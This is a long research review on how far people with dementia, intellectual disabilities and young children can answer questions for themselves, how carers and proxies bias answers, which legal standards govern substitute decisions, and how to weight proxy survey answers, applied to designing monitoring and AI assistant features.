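Most people with mild dementia or a mild intellectual disability can answer simple questions about themselves, and so can most children from about age eight. Younger children and people with more severe impairments often need help, and a helper can change the answer.

### Who can answer for themselves?

Lay, Crocker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring older people's understanding of the QOL-ACC*, asked 44 residents of Australian care homes to think aloud while they filled in the questionnaire, so the researchers could hear whether they understood it. Thirty-one had at most one problem and needed no help. Nine had several problems, and the other four had several problems and needed the interviewer's help. All four scored below 20 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a standard test of memory and reasoning.

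Lay and colleagues set the cut-off for reliable answers at a score of 17, but it rests on very few people. Only six residents had moderate impairment (a score of 10 to 20), and only one of them had almost no trouble answering. Some residents with no impairment also misread questions. One who had no pain couldn't work out how to answer when asked whether their pain was well managed.

Dementia also affects some answers more than others. *Shared decision-making on a 'life-and-care plan'*, a research protocol for long-term care, cites work by Whitlatch in which people became less able to answer factual questions after the early stages of dementia, while their ability to answer questions about preferences stayed more stable. A mother who can't say how often she fell last month may therefore still be able to say whether she wants a camera. But she has to understand what the camera does, which makes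 the question harder than one about what she likes for breakfast.

The most optimistic evidence on young children comes from Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle (2007). *How young can children reliably and validly self-report* analysed answers from 8,591 children aged 5 to 16 to the PedsQL, a quality-of-life questionnaire. Children aged five to seven chose between three faces, from happy to sad. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to related questions are, was 0.86 for the whole questionnaire at age five and about 0.9 from age eight. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 to compare groups, and alpha for the school questions was only about 0.6 at ages five to seven. Healthy five-year-olds scored 83 on average and chronically ill ones 75, so the answers seem to reflect something real.

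Varni earns money from the PedsQL. A bigger problem is that about 70% of the sample came from a postal survey, in which parents of the youngest children first filled in their own version and then helped the child, so some of the consistency in the children's answers may come from their parents.

*Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* (Hartman, Emons and Oort, 2026) compared two ways of asking 303 Dutch children aged five to seven about their quality of life. A parent read out the questions and wrote down the answers at home, and a trained psychology student did so at school.

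| Range across four areas of life | At home with a parent | At school with a student |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of children's answers (alpha) | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.53 |
| Correlation with the mother's answers | 0.40 to 0.54 | −0.13 to −0.04 |
| Correlation with the father's answers | 0.31 to 0.50 | −0.23 to 0.06 |

Hartman and colleagues think that parents probably helped by explaining words and prompting memories. Their figures allow a rough check on whether more consistent answers alone could explain the better agreement. Random error weakens a correlation, so if the true correlation is ρ, the one that researchers observe should be about

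ρ × √(α_child × α_parent)

For the combined emotional, social and school score, children's alpha, a measure of how consistently they answered related questions, was 0.74 at home and 0.64 at school. Mothers' alpha was 0.86 in both groups. The correlation between children's and mothers' scores was 0.54 in the home group. The schoolchildren's lower consistency alone should have reduced the correlation to about 0.50, but it was −0.11.

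Either the children at school understood the questions differently, or the parents' opinions influenced the answers at home. The second explanation is plausible because the parents had instructions to fill in their own version first. Kooijmans (2025), a doctoral thesis, also concludes that helping children and young people with self-report questionnaires introduces bias. But the Dutch comparison wasn't randomized, and alpha is an imperfect measure, because a child who always points to the same face will look very consistent.

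Answers that children give without their parents can mislead too. One five-year-old in the Dutch study said she had trouble walking but not running. She had tripped in the schoolyard that day, so she was answering about that day instead of the past month. A question about the present would probably suit a child that age better.

The format of a question can greatly affect how well people with intellectual disabilities are able to answer it. Vlot-van Anrooij, Tobi and colleagues (2018), in *Self-reported measures in health research for people with intellectual disabilities*, adapted two activity questionnaires with co-researchers who had intellectual disabilities. Forty adults filled them in, and 15 did so again two weeks later. In one questionnaire, people reported how many hours they spent sitting during various activities. One person answered "coffee" to a question about sitting while eating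 or drinking, and for seven of the eight activities the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the first and second answers was 0.36 or less. In the other, people ticked the days on which they did something, and seven of the 11 items had an ICC above 0.6.

The same people answered both questionnaires, so differences in ability can't explain the gap. The questionnaires covered different activities, though, and 15 people is a small sample. Ticking days is also less precise, since it doesn't show whether someone walked for ten minutes or two hours. And 31 of the 40 had help, so helpers may have influenced these answers too.

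Better questions won't reach everyone. In a Korean national survey, only 216 of 398 people with intellectual disabilities could answer a questionnaire about accepting their disability, according to *Psychometric Properties of the Disability Acceptance Scale in Individuals with Intellectual Disabilities* (2026). Self-report results therefore mostly describe the more able part of the group. But researchers also use proxies without explaining why. *Adapting Measures of Anxiety and Mood Disorders for Use with Autistic Adults* (2026), a systematic review, found 12 cases in which researchers had changed who answered a questionnaire, often by giving a self-report form to a parent, and most gave no clear reason.

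### When "yes" doesn't mean yes

*Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* (2024) describes how some people with intellectual disabilities say yes to everything, some say no to everything, and some pick the last option they hear. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* cites research in which harder questions produced more biased answers. *Questioning the answer* discusses work by Rapley and others, who argue that the tendency to say yes may depend as much on how the interviewer asks as on who answers.

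A survey team can estimate acquiescence by asking the question in two opposite ways. Suppose a share a of people say yes to anything, and a share p of the rest want their daughter to know when they go out. The team asks a random half "Do you want your daughter to know?" and the other half "Do you want to keep it private?" The shares who say yes should be

y₁ = a + (1 − a)p

y₂ = a + (1 − a)(1 − p)

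Adding these gives a = y₁ + y₂ − 1. If 58% say yes to the first question and 72% to the second, then a is 30% and p is 40%. If the team had asked only the first question, it would have found a majority for the alerts, even though most people with a real opinion were against them. The method assumes that nobody says no to everything and that the two questions are true opposites. With a single person, the team can ask both questions some time apart and treat two yeses as no answer.

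Tiredness and bad days are harder to correct for. Asking again on another day helps, and it is possible even when dementia is severe. In *Supporting Persons With Severe Dementia in Communicating Their Preferences*, Burshnic and Bourgeois (2020) interviewed 21 residents with severe dementia twice, a week apart, to check whether their preferences had changed. But some nursing home residents in *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia* (2025) found it tiring when staff, to avoid presuming, kept asking them what they wanted. One relative said that an educated guess by someone else gave her mother peace of mind.

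*The adaptation of self-report measures* (2022) reviewed 49 studies on adapting questionnaires for people with intellectual disabilities and found inconclusive evidence for most recommendations. Designers therefore have no proven list of adaptations to copy, so a team should at least try out its questions on a few of the people it wants to hear from.

### With the carer in the room

Dai and Moffatt went back over their own interviews to see how well they had heard people with dementia. Dai had interviewed five people with early- to middle-stage dementia, each with their main carer. She had also interviewed three other carers and four facilitators of a storytelling programme at a Canadian library, and observed eight of its sessions.

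The carers generally meant well and often helped. One woman stuttered when she was nervous, and the neighbour who cared for her reassured her that Dai hadn't come to criticize. Another carer brought out her husband's paintings, which got him talking. But carers also rephrased questions, expanded on answers and talked more than the people with dementia did. The painter said of his wife, "She does the talking. I do the listening."

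It is hard to tell whether a carer is helping someone answer or answering for them. Dai asked one woman what would make her go to a social event, and she said, "When you see the people." Her carer then explained at length what she thought the woman meant. The woman stayed silent, so Dai couldn't tell whether the explanation was right.

In another interview, a wife told her husband that he loved the maps at the library, and he replied, "Yes, I do." His yes was sincere. He later talked enthusiastically about maps without prompting, and Dai had seen him run his fingers along the coastlines at the library. A reader could not have known this from the transcript of that exchange alone, where his answer looks like a response to a leading question.

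The relationship also seemed to matter. The two women, one cared for by a neighbour and the other by a friend who had become her partner, were less likely to contradict their carers than the three men were to contradict their wives. The women may have felt less free to disagree with someone who had chosen to help them. If so, the problem could be worse with paid carers, but two women are too few to support a firm conclusion.

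Dai and Moffatt propose 12 guidelines. The most useful for a design team are probably these:

- get to know the person before the interview, and plan how to redirect a carer who takes over
- bring pictures or objects that relate to the person's own life
- have a second researcher or a camera record gestures and expressions, if this doesn't make people uncomfortable
- check what the carer says against another source
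- read the transcripts once more, looking only for places where the carer drowned the person out

Dai also wished she had returned to some questions later. One man said Mondays were quiet and Tuesdays less quiet, and she never found out whether he liked the therapists who came on Tuesdays. The guidelines are sensible, but they come from two researchers judging their own work. Nobody has tested whether interviewers who follow them get more accurate answers.

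### Joint and separate sessions

A research team can favour the carer before a workshop begins. In *Designing with Dynamics* (Hsu, Foster and colleagues, 2025), eight people with dementia and their relatives took part in workshops where they designed a robot to improve their relationship. Only the relatives kept a diary beforehand, and the researchers took the workshop topics from it. Sean, who was 84, said, "I've not seen the diary."

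In the first workshop, the researchers also asked participants to recall diary entries and to think up uses for unfamiliar robots in two minutes. Both people with dementia struggled, and their relatives took over. The researchers then held shorter sessions with one family at a time, using one robot and pictures of everyday situations, and didn't see the problem again.

In the most troubling exchange, Larry suggested a robot that would occasionally look into the bedroom of his mother, Marian, who was 99. When the researchers asked her whether this would help, she said "No." After Larry explained how it would check for signs of discomfort, she said it might help "a little". She also didn't want to ask a robot the time or use one to call her son. When a researcher asked whether it could monitor her sleep without her having to interact with it, she said yes.

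Hsu and colleagues took this to mean that Marian didn't want to talk to the robot. They may be right, in which case the questions uncovered a real distinction, but she may also have been tired of saying no. A requirement reading "Marian accepts monitoring at night" would leave out all her refusals.

Other participants with dementia wanted more involvement from their relatives. Reeve proposed a robot that would notice when he was getting upset, talk to him, and contact his wife so she could take over. Because Reeve is a primary user, his proposal counts against the idea that only carers want such alerts. Ron and his wife Rosanne disagreed about company rather than safety. He wanted a robot that would get the two of them to talk about their problems, while she wanted to leave the room and let the robot deal with him.

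Joint sessions reveal this kind of negotiation, which matters because the family will live with the system together. The carer can also supply details the person has forgotten. But a person who depends on the carer may not want to disagree in front of them. Separate interviews, such as Berridge's with mothers and their adult children, make disagreement easier to express. However, the interviewer loses the carer's help in understanding the person and learns less about who gives way at home.

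A team that can hold both separate and joint interviews should probably start with the primary user, either alone or accompanied by a supporter who has no stake in the answer. Dai and Moffatt cite a project that interviewed people with dementia first, while their experience of the technology was fresh, and their carers afterwards. The joint session can come last. If the user changes an answer in it, the team should keep both answers, because the carer may have given the user new information or worn them down.

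Interviewers should ask a daughter who cares for her mother three separate questions: "What would your mother say?", "What do you think is best for her?" and "What do you need?" The team can check the first answer against what the mother does say. "Should we switch the alerts on?" mixes all three questions, and the daughter may give her own decision instead of predicting her mother's answer. It also helps to ask what the daughter has seen or heard that makes her think so, because "She unplugged the last one" is much better evidence than "I know her".

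### Trials and behaviour

People find it hard to judge a device they have never used. Hsu's participants saw robots only on video, so even their clearest answers were about an imagined machine. With a working prototype, a team could show the mother a message, such as "Your mother went out at 10:15", and ask whether she wants her daughter to get it. Answering that question requires no memory and little imagination. A short trial can still mislead, since a person may tolerate something for two weeks that they would hate after a year.

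A trial also lets the team see what people do, which can correct what proxies assume, including when they underestimate people. At the library, one facilitator preferred videos of four to six minutes, and a carer said her husband had trouble following things after a few minutes. Dai then watched a roomful of people with dementia sit absorbed through a video of 15 to 20 minutes.

For someone who doesn't speak, behaviour may be the only direct evidence of what they want. Covering a camera, taking off a pendant, pushing a tablet away or leaving the room can all be signs of dissent, but each can have another explanation. A pendant, for example, may just be uncomfortable. One test is to switch the device on and off in alternating weeks and have an observer who doesn't know whether it is on record what the person does. If a woman avoids the living room only when the camera is running, she is probably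 avoiding the camera.

A team should stop and find out more when someone clearly shows dissent, but it shouldn't treat calm as consent. People who have learned that protest changes nothing may stop protesting, and nobody can object to something they don't notice, such as a hidden sensor that sends data to a daughter's phone. Behaviour is therefore good evidence of how someone feels about a noisy robot, but almost no evidence of how they feel about privacy.

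### Whose words are they?

Facilitated communication shows how badly well-meant help can go wrong. A helper, called a facilitator, supports the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while that person points to letters or types. The method spread quickly in the United States in the early 1990s. Families read fluent messages from children who, as far as anyone knew, couldn't read.

Researchers then tested who was writing. In the best-known experiment, which Wheeler and colleagues published in 1993, 12 autistic people and their facilitators looked at pictures of everyday objects. Neither could see the other's picture, and the autistic person had to type the name of what they saw. The typed answer was sometimes right when both had the same picture. When the pictures differed, it was never right, but it sometimes named the object in the facilitator's picture.

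Other controlled tests had similar results, and in 1994 the American Psychological Association stated that there was no scientific support for the method. Defenders objected that users were anxious during testing or had trouble finding words. That could explain wrong answers, but not why the answers named objects that only the facilitator had seen. Most facilitators seem to have been sincere and unaware that they were guiding the user's hand. Some messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and families were split up before anyone checked who had written the messages.

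The tests showed that the messages weren't a way to learn the users' thoughts or wishes, not that the users had none. They also aren't evidence against communication aids that people operate themselves, such as picture boards, switches and devices that follow the user's gaze, because nobody else has to touch the user or the device while the user is choosing. A helper can still limit what the person says by choosing the vocabulary. A woman whose board has pictures for "tired" and "hungry" but none for "leave me alone" can't use it to refuse a camera.

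When AI completes a user's sentences, it can again be unclear whose words they are. Suppose a woman who types slowly enters "daughter worry", and the software suggests "I'd like my daughter to get alerts so that she doesn't worry." She may have meant that her daughter worries too much. If typing a correction takes her five minutes, she may accept the sentence anyway.

Developers could adapt the picture test by showing the user something the model has no information about and checking whether the finished message describes it correctly. They could also randomize the order of the suggestions. If people choose "yes, send alerts" mainly when it comes first, the choice is weak evidence of what they want. Unlike a facilitator, software can keep an exact record of what the user entered and what the model added. A team that wants to know whether the woman accepts monitoring should store "daughter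 worry" next to the finished sentence, then ask her a question she can answer without suggestions.

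## When should a proxy's view decide, and when should it only inform?

A daughter may know more about her mother's falls than her mother does, but that doesn't entitle her to switch on a camera. As long as the mother can decide, with help if she needs it, her daughter's view should only inform the decision. Once the mother can't, someone else has to decide for her, and the main standards for doing that can give different answers.

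### Three standards, one camera

Suppose a woman with advanced dementia has started going out at night. A camera at her front door would alert her daughter, but the woman has always hated being watched. The software's designer has to choose which questions the daughter must answer before she can turn the camera on.

| Standard | What the software would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | What would your mother choose if she could still decide? | Camera off |
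| Best interests | What is best for your mother, all things considered? | Camera on if the danger outweighs her distress and loss of privacy |
| Best interpretation of will and preferences | What do her past life and her behaviour now tell you about what she wants? | Camera off, unless her behaviour suggests that she wants help |

The best-interests standard is more nuanced than the table suggests. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires anyone deciding in a person's best interests to consider that person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, but a serious enough danger can outweigh them.

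The standard of best interpretation comes from *General comment No. 1* (2014), in which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities explains Article 12 of the UN disability convention, on equal recognition before the law. The committee says that if significant efforts to find out what an adult wants have failed, the best interpretation of their will and preferences must replace a judgment about their best interests. The comment isn't legally binding, and many countries still use best interests. But the committee hasn't softened its position. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the committee's recommendation that North Korea abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making.

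Best interpretation and substituted judgment both aim at what the person wants, but they differ mainly in who holds the authority. Under substituted judgment, another person decides for the mother, usually after someone has found that she lacks mental capacity, meaning the skills to make the decision. The committee says that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away legal capacity, which is the standing to hold rights and act on them. It also rejects tests of whether a person can understand and weigh information, because authorities apply them mainly to disabled people and because they rest on the assumption that someone can measure the inner workings of the mind.

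The two standards can lead to different software designs when the daughter takes over the account. A "caregiver mode" that locks the mother out of her own settings could be compatible with substituted judgment, but it conflicts with the committee's reading of Article 12. Software that follows best interpretation would keep asking the mother simple questions and keep an off switch within her reach.

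Under either standard, the daughter still has to work out what her mother wants. Relatives often get this wrong, so the software should ask the daughter for her evidence as well as her answer.

### What if nobody can tell what the person wants?

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, points out that the committee's instruction is puzzling because it requires people to interpret someone's will exactly when they have failed to find out what it is, and they can't interpret a will they don't know.

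Skowron discusses two replies. The first is from the Canadian Association of Community Living, which accepted that interpretations can be uncertain but said that some are always better than others. The committee added the phrase after receiving the association's submission. The second is from Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn, who argue that others can reach some understanding of a person's values, views and beliefs even when the person's wish about a particular decision is unknowable. For example, a daughter may not know what her mother thinks of motion sensors, but remember that her mother never let anyone open her post.

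Skowron adds that interpreting people also changes what they want, so the "best" interpretation can't simply be the most accurate one. Offering someone a new option may give them a new preference, which can be good, but undermining their confidence can change their preferences too. Skowron would therefore judge the process by whether it responds to both the truth about the person and the rights in the convention. When researchers kept asking 99-year-old Marian about robots until she accepted one, they may have partly created the preference they recorded.

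These replies work well for people with a known history, but less well for a man who has had a profound intellectual disability since birth and has never shown that he understands what a camera does. His carers can tell whether he dislikes the sound of a device, but not whether he minds his sister seeing the data. Any interpretation of his wishes about the data would be a judgment about what is good for people in general, and calling it his preference would hide who made it. The convention still limits what others may decide because it gives him a right to privacy, and not knowing what he wants is no reason to treat him as if he had agreed.

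### Children

The committee rejects the best-interests standard only for adults. For children, Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes best interests a primary consideration. Article 12 also gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on all matters that affect them, and requires adults to weigh those views according to the child's age and maturity. Article 5 protects parents' right and duty to guide their children in a way that fits the children's evolving capacities.

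Together, these rules mean that deciding what is best for a child includes considering the child's view, and that parents should direct less as the child becomes able to decide more. Suppose a chatbot can send parents a weekly summary of their child's conversations. Parents of an eight-year-old could reasonably switch this on after explaining it and listening to any objections. If a 16-year-old objects, parents should need a specific reason to switch it on, such as recent threats from a stranger, and the company should offer something narrower, such as an alert in an emergency. Fixed legal age limits for chatbots are easier to enforce, but age is only a rough guide to a child's capacity to decide.

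Experts at an Oxford workshop suggested that parents and children decide together about location tracking and screen time limits (Salem, Hertog and colleagues, 2023, *Care, Autonomy, and Technology Workshop Report*). One participant spoke of parents "performing" good parenthood by using tools whose benefit is unclear. A parent who switches on tracking for that reason may not believe it is best for the child, so a company shouldn't treat the setting as a considered judgment about safety.

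### The dignity of risk

In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, an essay titled in the language of its time, Perske (1972) argued that overprotecting people with intellectual disabilities endangers their dignity and stops them from developing. Perske, who ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, had visited Denmark and Sweden to see how people there were putting ordinary risks back into disabled people's lives.

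In Stockholm, young people with intellectual disabilities had to learn to find their own way to a youth club in the city centre before they could become full members. In Örebro, a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed his hand. A foreman in the same district had 15 deaf workers with intellectual disabilities running heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so he taught them to watch for it.

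Perske wanted people to have a "fair and prudent" share of risk that matched their abilities, not the removal of every safeguard. The essay has had a lasting influence, and the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* treats the right to face risk as a foundation of the self-determination movement. But Perske gives no accident figures, so readers can't tell how often people were hurt under the Scandinavian approach.

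Some of the risks in the essay were the staff's idea. On outings, club leaders might arrange to be "called away" so that the members had to manage by themselves. This is evidence that people who speak for others don't always lean toward safety. It also shows that a proxy can impose risk as well as protection without asking.

Dignity of risk counts against AI restrictions such as the rule in Meng and colleagues' study that stopped a man from changing a reminder time without a second person's face recognition. If he understands the clock and the reminder is for lunch, a mistake would only make him eat late. People without a diagnosis don't need a second person present to change an alarm. Perske made a similar complaint about building codes that required special fire escapes and wiring for a small group of disabled residents, but not for a family of the same size in the same house. The designer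 should remove the face check, though a reminder to take insulin might still need a second confirmation.

Dignity of risk doesn't justify removing every restriction. In *dignity of risk* (2011), a blog post, the psychiatrist Jim Sabin describes being more cautious when a choice endangers other people who haven't consented, or when it doesn't seem to be a competent choice based on the person's values. Suppose an AI system shuts off the gas when a woman leaves her cooker on and walks away. She finds this humiliating, but the shut-off should stay because she lives in a block of flats and her neighbours never agreed to the risk of an explosion.

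It can still be narrow. The system doesn't need to stop her from cooking or tell her daughter about every forgotten pan. A social worker in *Supporting the Conditions for Healthy Cognitive Aging in Place Through Integrated Care* takes the same approach to clients who insist on going out for their mail. The staff make the walk safe instead of fetching the mail for them.

Sabin thinks a serious risk of physical harm to others should override a person's choice, but says that whether causing others anxiety should count is a matter for "legitimate ethical debate". For family carers, this anxiety is often the main issue.

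### What a carer can claim for herself

A daughter who will get up at 3 a.m. to answer the alerts has her own stake in them, because she may lose sleep, work and eventually her health. Salem and colleagues describe care as a negotiation between interests, including carers' labour rights and the needs of the people they care for. The daughter should have a say in how many alerts she gets, when they come and who responds if she can't, but being on call gives her no special authority over her mother's privacy.

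If the team records the daughter's need as her own rather than her mother's, it can look for the least intrusive way to meet it. The daughter may ask for an alert every time her mother gets out of bed, when she only needs to know whether she has to drive over. If her mother gets up three times a night, that would mean more than a thousand alerts a year. An alert only when her mother hasn't returned to bed within 45 minutes might meet the same need, while revealing much less about her mother and letting the daughter sleep. One participant in the Oxford workshop suggested starting from the least data that would address a recognized problem.

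Sometimes no design satisfies both mother and daughter. The daughter may say she can cover the nights only if there is a camera. She is entitled to set limits on what she does, and her mother can then choose between the camera, a paid carer if they can afford one, and nights without help. But a limit can become a threat. Berridge (2024) lists pressuring the older person, issuing ultimatums and concealing the device among the things families do when they have to work out monitoring alone. The UN committee's signs of undue influence include fear, threats, deception and manipulation, so by that standard it is wrong to hide a camera in a clock, no matter how tired the daughter is.

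Older people also make concessions without any pressure from a device. *Can You Keep a Secret?* is based on interviews with ten pairs of older adults with cognitive decline and their informal carers. Many of the older adults had given up some everyday tasks to spare their carers, even though this lowered their own quality of life. They kept some control by choosing which carer did which tasks and by not telling their adult children about all the care they received. An AI system with one shared "family" login would take that control away, so the user should choose who sees what.

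Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) ask who an AI agent should work for when it might have to report something that an older adult doesn't want shared. London, Razin and colleagues argue in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* that an assistant with access to the most private parts of someone's life should act as a fiduciary, meaning it has to serve that person's interests. They considered only people who buy and operate their own assistant. It seems right to extend the argument to an assistant that a daughter pays for and her mother uses, because paying for her mother's lawyer wouldn't entitle the daughter to read the file. The company can offer the daughter a separate assistant that works for her.

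### Handing over one decision at a time

People rarely lose the ability to make every decision at once. The law in England and Wales treats capacity as specific to a decision and accepts that it can fluctuate. Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, propose building this approach into AI systems that coordinate care at home. The system would keep separate records of what a person can decide, what they want and which actions are permitted. Each permission would cover a particular purpose, action, recipient and time. For example, a mother might allow the system to tell her daughter about missed medicines until March, but not about her movements. If a carer reported a concern, the system would ask someone to review it but wouldn't change any permissions.

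Medda and Gong tested their design on 18 simulated situations, and it handled all of them correctly. When they removed the memory that stored current consent, the system tried to contact a relative after the person had withdrawn permission. They wrote both the rules and the tests, and no patients took part, so the results show that software can follow such rules but not that families would be better off. The system also can't judge capacity, so somebody else has to, and the UN committee would object if that assessment took the decision away from the person. A designer can avoid part of this dispute by having the system offer more help when a user gives a confused answer, instead of locking the user out.

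AI assistants could also make handovers harder. London and colleagues (2026) define an "agency transfer point" as the point at which someone can no longer perform an important task and another person must take responsibility for it. An assistant that helps a woman pay her bills could postpone that point, but she will still reach it if her abilities decline further. By then, she may be much less able to say who should take over than she was when she first needed help. Her children may also have missed the decline because the bills were always paid.

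London and colleagues consider requiring older adults to make a contingency plan before they can use such a system, which would help ensure that a handover follows the user's wishes. But a requirement would exclude people who can't face the subject or, like some of Sim's participants, have nobody to name. The UN committee describes planning ahead as a right, with support for those who want it. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to ask for a plan during set-up and again every few months, but to work even if the user declines.

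The committee also says that the person should decide when an advance plan takes effect, without waiting for someone to find that they lack capacity. A mother could write that if she misses her tablets three days in a week, her daughter Anna takes charge of the tablets but not the money. London and colleagues also discuss using conversational AI to help people plan. But Sim and colleagues found that people seem to expect AI to make subjective decisions easier by supplying objective data. A woman can't learn from data whether she would rather risk a fall or have someone watch her, so the assistant should explain the trade-off and leave the choice to her.

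### Four people and the same alert

Suppose a system can tell a relative whenever the user goes out, and four people might have it in their homes.

If a woman with early dementia understands the alert and says no, it stays off, even if her daughter thinks this is unwise. The decision is the mother's, but the daughter can inform it by reminding her of last month's fall, admitting that she is worried, and raising the subject again if something changes.

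A man with an intellectual disability can answer if someone shows him the message his sister would receive and asks him in the morning, before he gets tired. He decides too, and he should also choose who helps him, preferably someone other than the sister who wants the alerts. If his answer changes from day to day, the team could ask about something smaller, such as a one-week trial. *When minimal assistance is not enough*, a study of older adults doing everyday tasks, recommends giving fuller help only where light verbal prompts no longer work. The same rule would suit decisions, since someone who needs a lot of help with one question may not need it with the next.

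A woman with severe dementia no longer understands the question, but years ago she told her son never to let anyone track her. Her past wish should normally decide, and the son's job is to report what she said, when she said it and what it was about. Her present behaviour also matters. Repeatedly pulling the sensor off the door would be a good reason to stop using an alert she had once agreed to, but if she had refused the alert, the fact that she now ignored it would not be a reason to start using it.

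This rule protects her privacy, but following it could lead to her death. If neighbours have found her outside in freezing weather, a door alert that records nothing else may be justified as an exception. The son would then be acting in her best interests but against her stated wish, so the record should attribute the decision to him and include a review date.

The last case is a man of 50 who has never communicated a view about anything like this, and whose 80-year-old mother has always looked after him. Her view should carry more weight than the proxy's in any of the other cases, because nobody knows him better. But much of what she knows could be lost when she dies. A parent in *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026), a study of technology for adults with intellectual disabilities, complained that "transfer of information between people is terrible" and hoped that AI could keep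 it in one place. The study warns that people can lose skills and independence when an established carer's knowledge is lost.

An AI system could preserve that knowledge, but it should store what the mother has seen, such as "he goes to the door when it rains", separately from what she concludes, such as "he isn't safe outside". New carers can then check whether the conclusion still holds. Since nobody can ask the man about the alert, an independent advocate should review the decision with her. If they switch the alert on, the record should list them as the decision-makers and leave his preference blank.

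## How much weight should proxy answers get, and how can they be corrected?

Answers from 25 primary users can be more useful than answers from 400 proxies, because surveying more proxies doesn't reduce a bias they share. If the team also surveys both the user and the proxy in some families, it can measure the bias and correct for it, but only among users who are able to answer.

### Where the bias comes from

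Suppose a team asks how much older women want a home assistant to tell their daughters when they go out, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). We can split a daughter's answer P into three parts:

P = V + b + e

V is the mother's own considered answer, b is the shared bias, and e is this daughter's noise, which averages zero across families. The noise can be related to V. For example, a daughter who always guesses near the middle of the scale will guess too high if her mother hates the idea and too low if her mother loves it.

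The bias is itself a sum:

b = misreading + overruling + the proxy's own needs

Suppose these parts average 2, 9 and 4 points, so b is 15. If the interviewer asks only what the mother would say, and the daughters answer only that question, the last two parts fall to zero and b falls to 2.

Stone's students nearly fit this pattern. They predicted their friends' safety choices with almost no bias but chose much more cautiously for them. In the Australian care homes, however, relatives got no closer to residents' average answer when they tried to answer as the resident would. A better question may reduce the bias, but the team has to check whether it did.

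In the model, b can also be positive or negative. Carers in Reamy's study underestimated how much their relatives cared about safety, so a team that lowered every carer's safety rating could make the ratings less accurate.

### The best weight for a given bias

Suppose the team has answers from 25 mothers and from 400 daughters in other families, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The variance of an average is the squared standard deviation divided by the number of answers. The mothers' average has a variance v_s of 400 / 25 = 16, and the daughters' average has a variance v_p of 400 / 400 = 1. The daughters' average is much more stable, but it is off by b.

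The team can mix the two averages, giving the daughters a weight w:

estimate = (1 − w) × mothers' average + w × daughters' average

If the mothers' answers are unbiased and the two groups are independent, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)²v_s + w²(v_p + b²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = v_s / (v_s + v_p + b²)

The table shows the result for four sizes of bias. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error. With the 25 mothers alone, the typical error is 4 points.

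| Daughters' bias | Best weight for daughters | Typical error with that weight | Typical error if all 425 answers count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 3.9 | 14.2 |

The daughters' average is as accurate as an average from 80 mothers if its bias is 2, but less accurate than an average from two mothers if its bias is 15, however many daughters answer. A team that averages all the answers together gives the daughters a weight of 0.94, which is a good choice only if their answers have almost no bias.

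But the team doesn't know the bias, b. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two averages, which has a variance of 16 + 1 = 17 and so a standard error of about 4.1 points. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) points out that estimating the bias this way is at least as hard as estimating the answer itself. No method of combining the two averages can beat the unbiased average at every level of bias.

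Oberst and colleagues simulated several methods, including one that puts the estimated bias into a more general version of the formula above. When both averages were equally precise, that method helped until the bias reached about two standard errors. Most of the methods did worst when the bias was three to five standard errors, which is large enough to do harm but still hard to detect. In the example, that range is 12 to 20 points, which includes the bias of 15.

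Another method is to pool the answers unless a statistical test finds a difference. With 25 mothers, the usual test would miss a bias of 8 points about half the time.

Underestimating the bias b is worse than overestimating it. If the bias is really 15 and the team assumes it is 2, the typical error is 11.5 points, nearly three times the error from using the mothers' answers alone. If the bias is really 2 and the team assumes it is 15, the typical error is 3.7 points, so the team wastes most of what the daughters know but does no worse than with the mothers' answers alone. A team that is unsure of the bias should therefore give unpaired proxies little weight.

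### Correcting with matched pairs

Suppose instead that the 25 mothers' own daughters also answer, along with 400 daughters whose mothers nobody has asked. The team can then use the daughters to adjust the mothers' average:

corrected average = mothers' average + k × (other daughters' average − paired daughters' average)

Suppose the mothers average 40, their own daughters 55 and the other daughters 51. The mothers' own daughters are 4 points keener on alerts than the other daughters, probably because these 25 families happen to be keener than most. If so, the 25 mothers are probably keener than most too, and their average should come down. With k at 0.4, it becomes 40 + 0.4 × (51 − 55) = 38.4. The bias of 15 is in the averages for both groups of daughters, so subtracting one from the other removes it, whatever its size or direction.

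The best k depends on the correlation ρ between mothers' and daughters' answers, and is almost equal to it when both sets of answers have the same standard deviation. In the example, the variance of the corrected average is

16 + 17k² − 32ρk

| Correlation | k | Variance | Mothers needed for the same precision without daughters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 (no correction) | 16 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 13.6 | 29 |
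| 0.4 | 1 | 20.2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 7.4 | 54 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the 400 daughters add as much information as interviewing almost 40 more mothers. At 0.4, they add only as much as about four, so a team would learn more by interviewing five more mothers. Agreement in the health studies was mostly closer to 0.4 than to 0.8. If k is too high, the correction makes the estimate worse than ignoring the daughters, because the noise from their answers outweighs the information they add.

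Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction since the 1970s. In *two-phase sampling*, researchers collect cheap information about many people and take an expensive measurement from only some of them. *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (Lumley and Chen, 2022) treats measurement error as an important special case, in which the cheap information correlates strongly with the expensive measurement. Daughters' answers fit this case if they correlate strongly with their mothers' answers.

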